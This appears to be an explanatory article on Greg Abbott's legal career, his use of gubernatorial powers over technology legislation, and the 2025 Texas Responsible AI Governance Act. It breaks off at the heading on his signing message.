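# Greg Abbott: legal career, governorship and influence on Texas law about artificial intelligence

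## What did Greg Abbott do as a judge and attorney general before he became governor?

Greg Abbott, a Republican lawyer and politician, has been governor of Texas since January 20, 2015. He sat on the Texas Supreme Court from January 1996 to June 2001 and was attorney general, the state's elected chief legal officer, from December 2002 to January 2015. As governor, he signed the state's main law on artificial intelligence in 2025 and halted grid approvals for new data centers in 2026, a few months before he lost his bid for a fourth term. He leaves office in January 2027.

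Abbott earned a finance degree from the University of Texas at Austin in 1981 and a law degree from Vanderbilt in 1984. He practiced law at Butler and Binion until 1992, then spent three years as a trial judge in Houston. In 1995 Governor George W. Bush appointed him to the Texas Supreme Court, the state's highest court for civil cases. Texans elect their judges, so Abbott had to run for election to keep his seat. He won 84% of the vote against a Libertarian in 1996 and 60% against a Democrat, David Van Os, in 1998.

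He resigned in June 2001 to run for lieutenant governor and went back to private practice at Bracewell & Giuliani. Several months into the campaign, the attorney general, John Cornyn, left to run for the U.S. Senate. Abbott switched races, beat the former Austin mayor Kirk Watson by 57% to 41%, and took office on December 2, 2002. He won again in 2006 and 2010, and by the time he left, he had served longer than any previous attorney general.

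### Two opinions on regulation

Two of the opinions Abbott wrote for the court deal with water regulation and how far judges may second-guess it.

*Barshop v. Medina County Underground Water Conservation District* (1996) concerned a law limiting pumping from the Edwards Aquifer, the main water source for south central Texas. In 1993 the Legislature created an authority to ration the water. The law capped the combined pumping of larger wells at 450,000 acre-feet a year, falling to 400,000 after 2007 (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). It gave priority for permits to people who could prove they had used the water between June 1972 and May 1993. A landowner who had never pumped might get no permit and be limited to an exemption for small household and livestock wells. Two local water districts, a cattle raisers' association and others sued, arguing that the state was taking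 their property without paying for it. The trial judge agreed, made 361 findings of fact and blocked the law before the authority had regulated anyone.

Abbott reversed that judgment for a unanimous court (*Judge's Comments on SB 1477*, an online reprint of the opinion). He rejected the state's argument that landowners had to lose water before they could sue. But because nobody had yet applied the law, the plaintiffs could only challenge it on its face, which meant showing that it would operate unconstitutionally in every case. A court hearing such a challenge presumes any facts that would make the statute valid, so the 361 findings counted for little, and the plaintiffs lost.

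Abbott's ruling let the regulator start work but expressly left open the main dispute, which was whether landowners own the water beneath their land before they pump it. It therefore did not settle what the regulator might owe them. The Texas Supreme Court answered the question only in 2012, long after Abbott had left the court, when it held that the state cannot take groundwater in place without adequate compensation.

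The other case, *Quick v. City of Austin*, came two years later. In August 1992, Austin voters approved the Save Our Springs Ordinance, which limited hard surfaces such as roofs and parking lots to between 15% and 25% of a site in the watersheds that feed Barton Springs. The ordinance also applied to land outside the city limits, and landowners there sued under a state statute that let courts overturn or modify such an ordinance if it was, among other things, arbitrary, unreasonable or inefficient. A jury found for the landowners, and the trial court struck down the ordinance. The court of appeals restored it, ruling that the statute was unconstitutional because it let judges redo the lawmaking.

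Abbott upheld the ordinance on different grounds. Environmental Law Reporter's *Quick v. City of Austin* (1998) reprints his reasoning. He wrote that the city was exercising lawmaking power delegated by the Legislature, and that the Texas Constitution bars courts from reviewing such a decision *de novo*, or afresh and without deference to the original decision. At oral argument, according to the Texas Supreme Court's transcript, he had asked why a court with the power to modify an ordinance would not be substituting its own policy judgment for the city's. He answered in the opinion that "modify" need only mean removing an invalid part and leaving the rest. He concluded that the statute was valid if judges read all of it as requiring deference to the city, but that the trial court could not ask a jury to decide the policy question again.

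The landowners therefore had what Abbott called an "extraordinary burden" to show that reasonable minds could not differ about the ordinance. They had strong evidence of financial harm. The city's own economist expected property values to fall by $229 million to $379 million over fifteen years, and some parcels had lost 90% of their value. The city replied that 86% of development applications had received a variance under its earlier rules, and it produced two developers who expected good profits under the new ones. Abbott concluded that this conflict in the evidence was enough to uphold the ordinance. A heavy loss in property value did not make it invalid, though an owner might still claim compensation in a separate suit. The court was unanimous, according to Barton Creek Time Stream's *Court Upholds SOS Ordinance* (1998), which preserves a newspaper report from the day after the ruling.

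In 2000, the Texas Supreme Court struck down a statute that let certain private landowners create their own water quality zones, because it unconstitutionally delegated the Legislature's power to private parties. Abbott was not among the six justices the Austin Monitor named in the majority. His absence is thin evidence, but it fits a judge who was reluctant to strike down laws, whichever side they helped, rather than one who favored regulators.

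### How the attorney general sues a company

The attorney general of Texas represents the state in civil cases, defends its laws in court and issues legal opinions when certain officials ask for them. In criminal cases, the office has only the powers that specific statutes give it. Abbott expanded its law enforcement division from about 30 people to more than 100. The office matters to technology companies mainly because it enforces consumer protection law, and only it can now bring court actions under the state's 2025 AI law.

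The Texas Attorney General's *Major Lawsuits & Settlements*, a list of cases the office kept for consumers, shows how such suits proceed. Complaints or a news report prompt an investigation. The office can issue civil investigative demands, which require a company to hand over information before any suit is filed. If investigators find a violation, the attorney general files a petition in state court in the name of Texas. The state typically asks for an injunction to stop the practice, a civil penalty for each violation and restitution for customers. In those years the maximum penalty under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the state's general consumer protection statute, was $20,000 per violation.

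An injunction can matter more than a penalty because it can preserve money for refunds. In May 2006, Abbott sued BioPerformance, which sold a supposedly fuel-saving pill made of the active ingredient in mothballs. Within about two weeks, a court had frozen millions of dollars, which later helped refund customers more than $7 million.

Many cases end in an agreed judgment, which the two sides negotiate and a judge signs. Others end in a written promise to comply. Neither requires a company to admit wrongdoing, and Dell admitted none in 2009 when it agreed to change its financing, warranty and rebate practices and contribute $162,500 to a restitution fund.

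### The Sony BMG suit

The best-known technology case of Abbott's tenure concerned music CDs, sold by the record company Sony BMG in 2005, that put copy-protection software on buyers' computers. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2005) states that a license agreement appeared when someone put one of these discs into a Windows computer. If the buyer clicked "agree", the disc installed Sony BMG's media player and put a program named XCP inside a Windows system folder. It also installed a small driver that hid every file and folder whose name began with a particular five-character prefix. The XCP files had this prefix, so a buyer who searched the computer for them would find nothing.

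One of the hidden programs ran constantly and used memory even when the player was closed. The driver was not needed to play music, since a buyer could delete it and still use the disc as before. To remove XCP, a buyer had to contact customer service twice, once for a patch that revealed the files and again to have them removed. The worst problem was that the driver hid any file with the right prefix, no matter who wrote it, and news reports soon described viruses that exploited this. The Register (2006) explained that XCP was called a "rootkit" because it took over basic system functions and then hid itself.

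Abbott sued under a new Texas statute that closely fitted these facts, the Consumer Protection Against Computer Spyware Act. The act had taken effect only that September, according to The Austin Chronicle's *AG on Sony Spyware* (2005), so Abbott's suit was the first under it. The state relied on three provisions, which prohibited renaming or moving software so that the owner could not find and remove it, using deceptive file names to avoid detection, and falsely claiming that a program was needed to play music or other content. The state asked for $100,000 per violation.

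None of the three counts required proof that Sony BMG had spied on anyone. The original petition concerned hidden software and false statements, both of which the Legislature had labeled "spyware." The company maintained that it had collected no personal data without consent, and an outside audit it commissioned supported this claim, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Sony BMG Settles Suit over CD Rootkit Software* (2006). However, The Register reported that MediaMax, another copy-protection program on Sony BMG discs, sent user information back to its maker.

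Abbott filed the suit on Monday, November 21, 2005 (Texas Attorney General, 2005, *Attorney General Abbott Brings First Enforcement Action In Nation Against Sony BMG*; Los Angeles Times, *Sony BMG Sued Over Anti-Piracy Software*). By then Sony BMG said it had recalled the affected discs, but state investigators had bought several titles in Austin shops the evening before. Some later accounts place the suit in December, probably because Abbott expanded it on December 21 (Smith, 2005, *Abbott Expands Sony Spyware Suit*). He now alleged that MediaMax installed itself even when a user rejected the license (Fox News, *Texas Adds New Claim to Sony BMG Lawsuit*). He also added claims under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, including that the company had misrepresented the quality of its goods (Smith, 2006, *Sony CDs Busted by AG*).

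The case ended on December 19, 2006, with a settlement that gave Texas $750,000 in civil penalties and costs. California settled the same day for the same amount, so the $1.5 million often cited is the total for both states. Another 40 states received $4.25 million under a separate agreement a few days later. The Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces Settlement over Hidden Software CDs* (2006) put Arizona's share at about $310,000. Customers whose computers were damaged could claim between $25 and $175.

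Texas officials estimated that stores in the state had sold about 130,000 discs with XCP, so the payment came to less than $6 a disc. The state had asked for $100,000 per violation. According to Abbott's announcement, reproduced in Computer Crime Research Center's *Sony spyware action* (2006), the settlement also barred Sony BMG from selling CDs with software that hid its own files. The company had to destroy its existing stock of XCP and MediaMax discs and accept independent monitoring of any software-enhanced music CDs for five years. If Sony BMG used copy protection again, it had to explain the copy protection to buyers before and after the sale, supply an easy uninstaller and warn customers of security flaws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reviewed the Texas agreement in *State AGs Reach Settlement Sony BMG Rootkit Debacle* (2006) and credited the attorneys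 general with winning important relief beyond what private litigation had obtained.

Abbott brought other cases against technology and data companies, most of which were less inventive. The Texas Attorney General's 2005 progress report lists a suit against Vonage, then the country's largest internet telephone company, for failing to make clear that its service did not include traditional 911 calling. In May 2007 Texas and 43 other states settled with ChoicePoint, a data broker that had suffered a widely reported security breach in 2005. ChoicePoint agreed to reimburse victims of identity theft and to check its customers more carefully, so that criminals could not obtain personal records by posing as legitimate clients. Two months later AOL agreed with Texas and 48 other states to let subscribers cancel online.

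Some of Abbott's privacy cases concerned paper documents. In 2007 he sued CVS and RadioShack under a 2005 law protecting customer records, after investigators found that stores had thrown papers with card numbers and other personal details into the trash.

### Suits against Washington, and caps on damages

As attorney general, Abbott built his national reputation by suing the Obama administration. He told fellow Republicans in 2013 that his job was to go to the office, sue Barack Obama and go home. The agencies he sued included the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Education and the Department of Health and Human Services, which was carrying out Obama's health insurance law.

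Abbott filed 31 suits against the Obama administration as attorney general. Texas filed at least 44 in all, but that total includes suits from Obama's last two years in office, when Abbott was governor and Ken Paxton had succeeded him as attorney general.

He also defended Texas against lawsuits. In 2005 he argued in person before the U.S. Supreme Court for a Ten Commandments monument on the state Capitol grounds, and won 5–4. He later defended the state's ban on same-sex marriage, without success.

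Abbott wanted limits on private lawsuits. In 2003 he supported the Legislature's $250,000 cap on noneconomic damages in medical malpractice cases. These damages compensate for harms such as pain rather than lost wages or medical bills. Lawmakers did not index the cap to inflation. Abbott also backed a $750,000 limit on punitive damages stemming from noneconomic losses.

Critics, mostly Democrats, accused Abbott of tilting the courts toward defendants. He had himself received a settlement in a personal injury case, though of a nonmedical kind for which Texas does not cap damages. The criticism resurfaced in March 2014, when he moved to intervene in three federal suits on the side of a hospital, Baylor Plano. Patients alleged that it had let a neurosurgeon operate despite knowing he was dangerous. Abbott cited the cap on malpractice damages and a change in the law that had removed gross negligence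 from the definition of malice.

Abbott was already running for governor by then, having entered the race in July 2013 after Rick Perry announced that he would not seek another term. Abbott defeated the Democratic state senator Wendy Davis in November 2014.

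## How can a Texas governor advance or stop a technology bill, and how has Abbott done so?

A Texas governor cannot introduce a bill or vote on one. The office's formal powers over legislation are mostly to give a subject priority early in the process and to veto a bill after lawmakers have adjourned, when they can no longer override the veto. Abbott has used both powers a good deal. Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist at the University of Houston, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that a governor is "as powerful as they're able to make themselves" with these modest tools.

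### Emergency items

The Legislature meets in regular session for at most 140 days, starting in January of odd-numbered years. Under the state constitution, members can only file bills and resolutions for the first 30 days, and committees can begin hearings during the next 30, as Community Impact (2019) explains. The constitution also bars either chamber from passing bills in those 60 days unless four fifths of the chamber votes to suspend the rule or the governor declares the subject an emergency item, according to TCJL, a group that lobbies for limits on lawsuits.

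The 2025 session opened on January 14, and Abbott named his emergency items on February 2, so bills on those subjects could reach a vote about forty days before the rest. Emergency status also gets around the barriers to introducing a bill late in the session, and it shows the Capitol what the governor cares about most (The Texas Tribune's *Emergency Items Over the Years*, 2015). But legislators don't have to vote for these bills. Abbott made school choice, meaning public money for private schooling, an emergency item in 2023, and it failed that year.

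| Regular session | Abbott's emergency items | Bills he vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Early education, university research, transportation funding, border security, ethics | 42 (including resolutions) |
| 2017 | Child protective services, sanctuary cities, ethics, a convention to amend the U.S. Constitution | 50 |
| 2019 | Property taxes, public education, disaster response, school safety, mental health | 56 |
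| 2021 | Broadband, police funding, bail, elections, pandemic liability | 20 |
| 2023 | Property taxes, COVID-19 restrictions, school choice, school safety, bail, border security, fentanyl | 76 |
| 2025 | Property taxes, water, teacher pay, career training, school choice, bail, Texas Cyber Command | 26 |

AI was never an emergency item, but two of the items directly concerned technology. In his 2021 State of the State address, Abbott asked for wider broadband access. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, welcomed this request even though it disliked most of the speech (*Gov. Abbott’s State of the State*). The Legislature responded with House Bill 5, which created a broadband office under the state comptroller.

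The other was the Texas Cyber Command, which TASA, the state's association of school administrators, lists among the seven items from the 2025 address. Abbott wanted a new agency in San Antonio to defend state and local governments against cyberattacks. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who also wrote TRAIGA, introduced the proposal as House Bill 150. Abbott signed it on June 2, four months after the address, and it took effect in September. The act moved the state's main cybersecurity work from the Department of Information Resources, which oversees state computer systems, to the new command. The governor appoints the command's chief, and Abbott chose Timothy White, a retired vice admiral.

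All seven of the 2025 emergency items became law, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Special Session Date, Initial Agenda*. It is hard to say how much the emergency label helped the Cyber Command bill. Abbott signed it on the last day of the session, so the right to an early vote probably mattered less than the public signal that he wanted the bill passed.

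### Ten days, or twenty

Once both chambers have passed a bill, the governor can sign it, veto it or do nothing, in which case it becomes law. Texas has no "pocket veto", which lets a U.S. president defeat a bill by leaving it unsigned after Congress adjourns (Texapedia's *Definition of Veto*). In 2021 Abbott signed 1,034 bills and let another 105 take effect without his signature, by Texas Scorecard's count.

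Article IV, Section 14 of the Texas constitution, which a Texas Legislature resolution reprints, gives the governor ten days after a bill arrives, not counting Sundays, to decide on it. If the Legislature adjourns before those days run out, the governor has twenty days from adjournment, Sundays included.

The 2025 session ended on Monday, June 2. For a bill that reached Abbott on Monday, May 12, his ten days ran out on Friday, May 23, and lawmakers would have had ten days left to override a veto issued that day. For a bill that arrived on May 28, the ten days would have run to June 9, past the end of the session, so the longer period applied and Abbott had until midnight on Sunday, June 22.

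Abbott used nearly all the time he had to act on bills. In mid-June, ten major technology bills still awaited his decision, including five on AI (GovTech's *10 Tech Bills Still Sitting on the Governor's Desk*). On June 22 he signed five AI bills, including TRAIGA, for which he also filed a signing message. Less than an hour before midnight, he vetoed a ban on THC products that his own party had passed (Axios' *Abbott vetoes Texas THC ban*, 2025).

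The late date matters because lawmakers can override a veto only while they are in session. The governor returns a vetoed bill with written objections to the chamber where it began. If two thirds of the members present vote for it again, it goes to the other chamber, where a two-thirds vote makes it law. After adjournment, lawmakers cannot call themselves back to vote, since only the governor can call a special session. Even if the governor called one, it could not revive the bill under the usual reading of the constitution, which requires an override to come in the session in which the governor rejected the bill.

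Most bills pass near the end of a session, so most vetoes come too late for lawmakers to override. James Henson of the Texas Politics Project told Texas Public Radio (2021) that governors know "all they have to do is wait." The Legislature last overrode a veto in 1979. In 2023 Abbott vetoed 76 bills, only two of them while lawmakers could still respond. The Texas Tribune found that 71 of the 76 had passed both chambers with more than two thirds of the vote. The Legislature might not have overridden all 71 vetoes, since members who had voted for a minor bill might not have wanted to fight the governor over it.

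Senator Brian Birdwell, a Republican, proposed a constitutional amendment to let lawmakers meet briefly after a session to reconsider vetoed bills. At least 25 other states let lawmakers override vetoes after a session. The Senate passed his proposal unanimously in April 2025, but it stalled in the House and never reached the voters.

### Vetoing part of a budget

The governor can veto part of a bill only when the bill spends money. In a budget, he can strike one item and sign the rest. If a bill regulates technology without funding anything, he cannot delete a fine he thinks too high or a definition he thinks too broad. He has to accept the whole bill, reject it, or get lawmakers to change it before it reaches him.

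Abbott has interpreted his power to veto budget items broadly. In his first session he used it to cut $295 million (Whittaker 2015, *Lege Lines*). A dispute followed over whether some of the provisions he struck were spending items or only instructions to agencies on how to use their money. Attorney General Ken Paxton sided with Abbott and advised that a provision's label does not determine whether it is a spending item (Texas Legal Guide, *Article IV, Section 14 of the Texas Constitution*).

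Abbott used the power in 2021 after House Democrats walked out to block an elections bill. He struck the Legislature's own funding from the budget, NBC DFW reported. Lawmakers could restore the money only in a special session, which he would have to call.

### What Abbott has vetoed, and why

Bill authors try to learn of a governor's objections in time to address them, but they don't always succeed. The Texas House Research Organization's *Vetoes of Legislation, 86th Legislature* (2019) prints Abbott's reason for each veto that year with the bill author's reply. Abbott vetoed two bills on court paperwork by Representative Terry Canales, who said that his staff had gone over both with the governor's office and heard no concerns, and that no legislator had voted against either.

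Abbott has vetoed some bills for reasons that had little to do with their content. In June 2023 the House and Senate could not agree on how to cut property taxes, and Abbott began vetoing other bills pending an agreement. He vetoed 30 in one day, and in many of his explanations he said that the Legislature had to concentrate on property tax cuts first. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, a Republican who presides over the Senate, publicly criticized him for it. Senator Sarah Eckhardt, a Democrat whose bill would have let teachers serve on the boards that hear property tax appeals, insisted that its veto was not about policy (The Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott vetoes more than 70 bills amid property tax impasse* (2023)). That may have been true of most of the vetoes that month but perhaps not of hers, since Abbott vetoed a similar bill in 2025, when there was no such standoff, and said that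 it could compromise the boards' judgment.

Whether a technology bill becomes law can therefore depend on both the governor's view of the bill and his view of what else the Legislature has failed to do.

Only one of the bills Abbott vetoed in 2017, 2019 and 2025 was about AI. House Bill 449, from 2025, would have outlawed making or distributing sexually explicit "deepfakes", AI-generated images that look like a real person. Abbott vetoed it because the Legislature had also passed Senate Bill 441, which he called more comprehensive (McClenagan (2025), in *These are the 26 bills vetoed by Gov. Greg Abbott*), so the veto isn't evidence of hostility to AI regulation.

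His other vetoes of technology bills show more clearly what he objects to. In 2019 he vetoed House Bill 3490, which would have made it a crime to post repeated messages online in a way likely to harass, abuse or torment someone. Abbott said he wanted to fight cyberbullying, and had signed a law against it in 2017, but he called this bill "overbroad" because it could cover people who repeatedly criticized elected officials on websites. Its author, Representative Sheryl Cole, replied that the House had already made the wording narrower than the rest of the state's harassment law. Cole also said the governor's staff had promised to help with a new version.

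That year he also vetoed House Bill 3082, which would have made it a crime to fly a drone near a prison or refinery through criminal negligence. Existing law covered only people who did so intentionally or knowingly. Abbott wrote that a careless flight over a railroad switching yard should not send anyone to jail. The bill's author, Representative Jim Murphy, answered that an accidental drone strike on a chemical plant could be as dangerous as a deliberate one. Abbott vetoed a third bill, which would have let each county decide whether to require electronic bids for its contracts, because bidders would face different rules in different counties.

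In 2021 Abbott vetoed House Bill 2667, on the state fund that subsidizes rural telephone service, objecting to the new fees it would have imposed. The contents list of the House Research Organization's *Vetoes of Legislation* (2017) includes no bill on AI or the internet among the 50 vetoed that year.

These are mostly a lawyer's objections, about loose drafting and new crimes. Abbott wanted a good deal of regulation of social media, and none of these objections implies that the state should leave technology companies alone.

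### Special sessions and the social media law

A special session lasts up to 30 days, and lawmakers can legislate only on subjects the governor has chosen. The governor can add subjects or call another session when the first one ends. In June 2025 Abbott's first list was mostly bills he had just vetoed and wanted revised. It also included Senate Bill 1758, on cement kilns near a semiconductor wafer plant, which he had not vetoed (TCTA's *Abbott vetoes bills, calls special session*). After floods killed more than a hundred people in July, he replaced the list with an 18-item agenda that began with flood warnings.

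Abbott used this power to revive a failed proposal that became House Bill 20, the social media law. In early 2021 he backed a proposal to stop large platforms from removing posts because of the views in them, which he and other Republicans said was happening to conservatives. The Senate passed a version, but the House ran out of time. Abbott put the subject on the agenda of a special session in July, but House Democrats left the state, again over the elections bill, and the House had too few members present to do business. He included the subject again when he called a second special session in August. Enough members returned, and both chambers passed House Bill 20 and restored their own funding. Abbott signed the social media bill on September 9.

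The law covers platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. It bars them from removing or demoting a Texan's posts because of viewpoint, and requires them to publish their content rules and handle complaints about removals. Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued, arguing that choosing what to publish is protected speech. Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, blocked the law in December 2021. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld it in September 2022, in an opinion by Andrew Oldham, Abbott's former general counsel.

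In July 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the Fifth Circuit's decision without deciding whether the law was valid. The trade groups had challenged the law on its face, as the landowners did in the *Barshop* aquifer case that Abbott decided in 1996. The test is a little easier to meet in free speech cases, where the challenger has to show that a law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. But the lower courts had looked mainly at news feeds such as Facebook's and had hardly considered the law's effect on other services, such as direct messages. A majority of the justices still wrote that a platform's choices about its feed are protected expression, and that Texas could not override them just to get a better balance of views. The Fifth Circuit sent the case back to Pitman's court in November 2024 for the fuller analysis. The majority's reasoning on feeds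 makes the law's main provision hard for Texas to defend.

### The App Store Accountability Act

On May 27, 2025, Abbott signed Senate Bill 2420, which requires app stores, chiefly Apple's and Google's, to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or buys something inside one. Developers must also rate their apps for four age groups. The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had phoned Abbott to ask him to change or veto the bill.

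Abbott had a political reason not to oblige Cook, whatever he thought of the argument. The bill had bipartisan support, as the Fifth Circuit (2026) noted, and six days remained in the session, so lawmakers would have had a rare chance to override a veto issued that day.

The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2026. CCIA and a student group sued, and their cases also went to Pitman. In December 2025 he blocked the law, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment, and compared it to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door. The Fifth Circuit let Texas start enforcing it in late May 2026 (Cobler and Nguyen, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, 2026). On July 6 Justice Samuel Alito denied two requests to block it again, each in a single sentence (ABC13 Houston, *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing a law requiring age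 verification*, 2026).

On August 4, three Fifth Circuit judges heard arguments on whether Texas could keep enforcing the law during the months or years a full case on its constitutionality would take (CCIA (2026)). *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (Swift (2026)) reported that the judges asked whether an app store is more like a bookstore or a shopping mall, and that they seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman. Texas could continue enforcing the law in the meantime.

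### Powers that need no bill

Abbott can also act without the Legislature by appointing officials and instructing state agencies. He names the members of hundreds of boards and commissions, usually with the Senate's consent. These include the PUC, the electricity regulator, which became important when he halted grid approvals for data centers in 2026. But Texans elect several other executive officers separately, including the attorney general, so Abbott cannot order anyone to bring a case under TRAIGA.

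On December 7, 2022, Abbott told state agencies to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from government devices and gave them until February 2023 to adopt their own policies. He cited the risk that China's government could get the data the app collects. Public universities applied the ban too, and some blocked TikTok on campus networks. A group of technology researchers sued because professors could no longer study the app on university equipment. Pitman upheld the ban in December 2023 as a reasonable restriction on the state's own property, though he ruled against the state on both House Bill 20 and the app store law.

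By then the Legislature had put the TikTok ban, which Abbott first ordered in a letter to agency heads, into a statute, Senate Bill 1893. The statute also increased the governor's power, because it lets him add other social media apps to the ban by proclamation.

On January 31, 2025, Abbott banned DeepSeek from government devices, days after the Chinese company's cheap and capable AI model alarmed American investors. The order also covered the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8 and three stock-trading apps. Other Texans could keep using all of them because the order applied only to state agencies.

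## Why did Abbott sign the Texas AI law when some allies urged a veto?

The only reason Abbott gave for signing TRAIGA was that nobody yet knew whether Congress would forbid states to enforce laws like it. He did not praise the law or defend any part of it. The free-market groups that wanted a veto had already won much of what they asked for, because Capriglione, the bill's author, had replaced his first draft with a much narrower one three months before the signing.

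### The first draft and the rewrite

Capriglione filed the first version, House Bill 1709, on December 23, 2024, according to *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) by the Transparency Coalition (TCAI), a Seattle nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. He borrowed heavily from a 2024 Colorado law on "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or medical care.

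According to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025), the draft would have required companies that built or used high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination, assess each system's impact every year, disclose its limitations, and tell consumers when AI played a part in an important decision about them. Capriglione hoped the draft would be a "red state model" for other Republicans to copy.

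Before the session opened, 24 people from free-market groups wrote to lawmakers to oppose the draft. Their letter appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*. The signers included Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and Adam Thierer of R Street. They argued that small firms would struggle most with compliance costs, helping large technology companies, and that open-source developers would avoid Texas. They also noted that Colorado's governor had voiced concerns about his state's law and asked Congress for a national standard.

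House Bill 1709 never reached a committee. On March 14, 2025, Capriglione filed House Bill 149, which dropped the duties on high-risk systems and instead banned some kinds of intentional misuse.

Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* attributes the change to criticism from business and free-market groups. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), links it to President Trump's January 2025 order against burdensome rules on AI companies. Latham & Watkins lawyer Robert Brown suggested to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that one goal may have been to placate federal lawmakers who wanted a moratorium on state AI laws. But Capriglione said he had done most of the work before Congress proposed a moratorium, which counts against Brown's suggestion.

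None of these accounts mentions the governor's office taking part in the rewrite. Abbott may still have been involved, since his staff sometimes go over bills privately with their authors, but there is no evidence that he asked for the changes.

The House passed the new bill 146–3 in April, and the Senate passed an amended version 31–0 in May. Opposition grew a little at the end, when 17 House members voted against accepting the Senate's amendments.

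### What the act bans

The act covers almost any AI system that a Texan might use, but nearly all its prohibitions require intent. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also bars developing or deploying one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, or with the sole intent of infringing someone's constitutional rights. The act bans systems made solely to produce child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes, and chatbots intentionally designed to describe sexual conduct while posing as a child.

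The intent requirement matters most for discrimination. If an employer's hiring software rejects far more older applicants than younger ones, lawyers call this a disparate impact. Under TRAIGA, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove intent, so the attorney general would need more evidence, such as emails showing that the employer wanted this result. House Bill 1709 would have required the employer to take reasonable care to prevent the disparity, regardless of intent.

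The discrimination ban also exempts insurers that insurance law already covers, and it treats federally insured banks as compliant if they follow banking law. Capriglione told IAPP that an insurer whose AI wrongly turned down 5,000 homeowners could be liable for each refusal. That seems doubtful, given the exemption and the need to prove intent.

Government faces stricter rules. State agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even if it's obvious, and health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment. Government bodies may not use AI to assign people "social scores" that lead to unjustified treatment. They also may not use it to identify someone from biometric data without consent if gathering the data would violate the person's rights. The act's definition of a government body excludes public universities and hospital districts, so these two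 bans don't apply to them.

TRAIGA also creates a "sandbox", in which the Department of Information Resources can let a company test an AI system for up to 36 months without the licenses it would otherwise need. The state cannot punish the company for breaking a rule that the department has waived, but the department cannot waive TRAIGA's own bans.

A seven-member Texas Artificial Intelligence Council advises the Legislature and state agencies. The governor appoints three members and picks the chair, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. The council cannot issue binding rules, and the act overrides any city or county rules on the use of AI.

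### Who can enforce it

Only the attorney general can sue a company under TRAIGA, but consumers can complain through a web page that the act required the attorney general to set up by September 1, 2026. After a complaint, the office can issue a civil investigative demand, a tool it already used in consumer cases when Abbott was attorney general. The office can ask what data trained an AI system, what the system's known limitations are and how the company monitors it.

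If the attorney general decides that a company has broken the law, he must notify it in writing and wait 60 days. He cannot sue if the company fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise a court can impose these penalties:

| Type of violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable, or breaking a written statement that the problem is fixed | $10,000 to $12,000 per violation |
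| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 per violation |
| Continuing | $2,000 to $40,000 per day |

The attorney general can also seek an injunction. Once a court has found a violation, a state licensing agency can suspend or revoke the offender's license or add a fine of up to $100,000, but only if the attorney general recommends it.

The law gives defendants considerable protection. The court presumes that a company used reasonable care until the state shows otherwise. A company is not liable if someone else used its system in a prohibited way, or if it found the violation through its own testing. It is also not liable if it found the violation in an internal review while substantially following a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

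### The case for a veto

R Street and other free-market groups asked Abbott to veto the bill because they thought it would hinder AI development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025). In March, Thierer had written that the revised bill "sheds the most heavy-handed elements" of the first draft (R Street Institute's *Virginia Gov. Vetoes AI Bias Bill, Citing Industry Impact*). But after the final vote he told Pluribus News that the bill was still "excessive regulation of AI commerce and speech" and that Congress should deal with these questions. He also predicted a court challenge.

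Other opponents had made their case to the Legislature. Czerniawski (2025), an analyst at Americans for Prosperity, told a House committee that Virginia's Republican governor had just vetoed a bill similar to House Bill 1709, partly because existing laws already protected consumers. The trade group NetChoice objected that the bill did not define "intent" clearly and that it tried to revive the limits on content moderation in House Bill 20, the social media law. Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* emphasized the cost, which state budget analysts put at more than $25 million over the first two years, with about twenty new employees.

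Two of these objections were weaker by the time the bill reached Abbott. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025), the bill would have restricted the use of AI to limit people's access to political content, but the signed act contains no such restriction. The act also addresses the cost objection by excusing an agency from any new duty that the Legislature has not specifically funded.

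The argument that Texas already had the laws it needed is harder to answer. In September 2024, nine months before Abbott signed TRAIGA, Attorney General Ken Paxton used ordinary consumer protection law to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies. The company sold generative AI to hospitals and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000.

Supporters replied that companies would be better off with a few clear rules. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, told The Texas Tribune that the industry had asked for "protection against a litigious hellscape", and the bill blocked private lawsuits. Kevin Welch, president of the digital-rights group EFF-Austin, liked the bill's focus on "real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios" but thought it would have little force unless citizens could sue. The Transparency Coalition urged Abbott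 to sign.

So Abbott's allies were split, but not one senator had voted against the bill. MultiState expected him to sign it.

### The signing message

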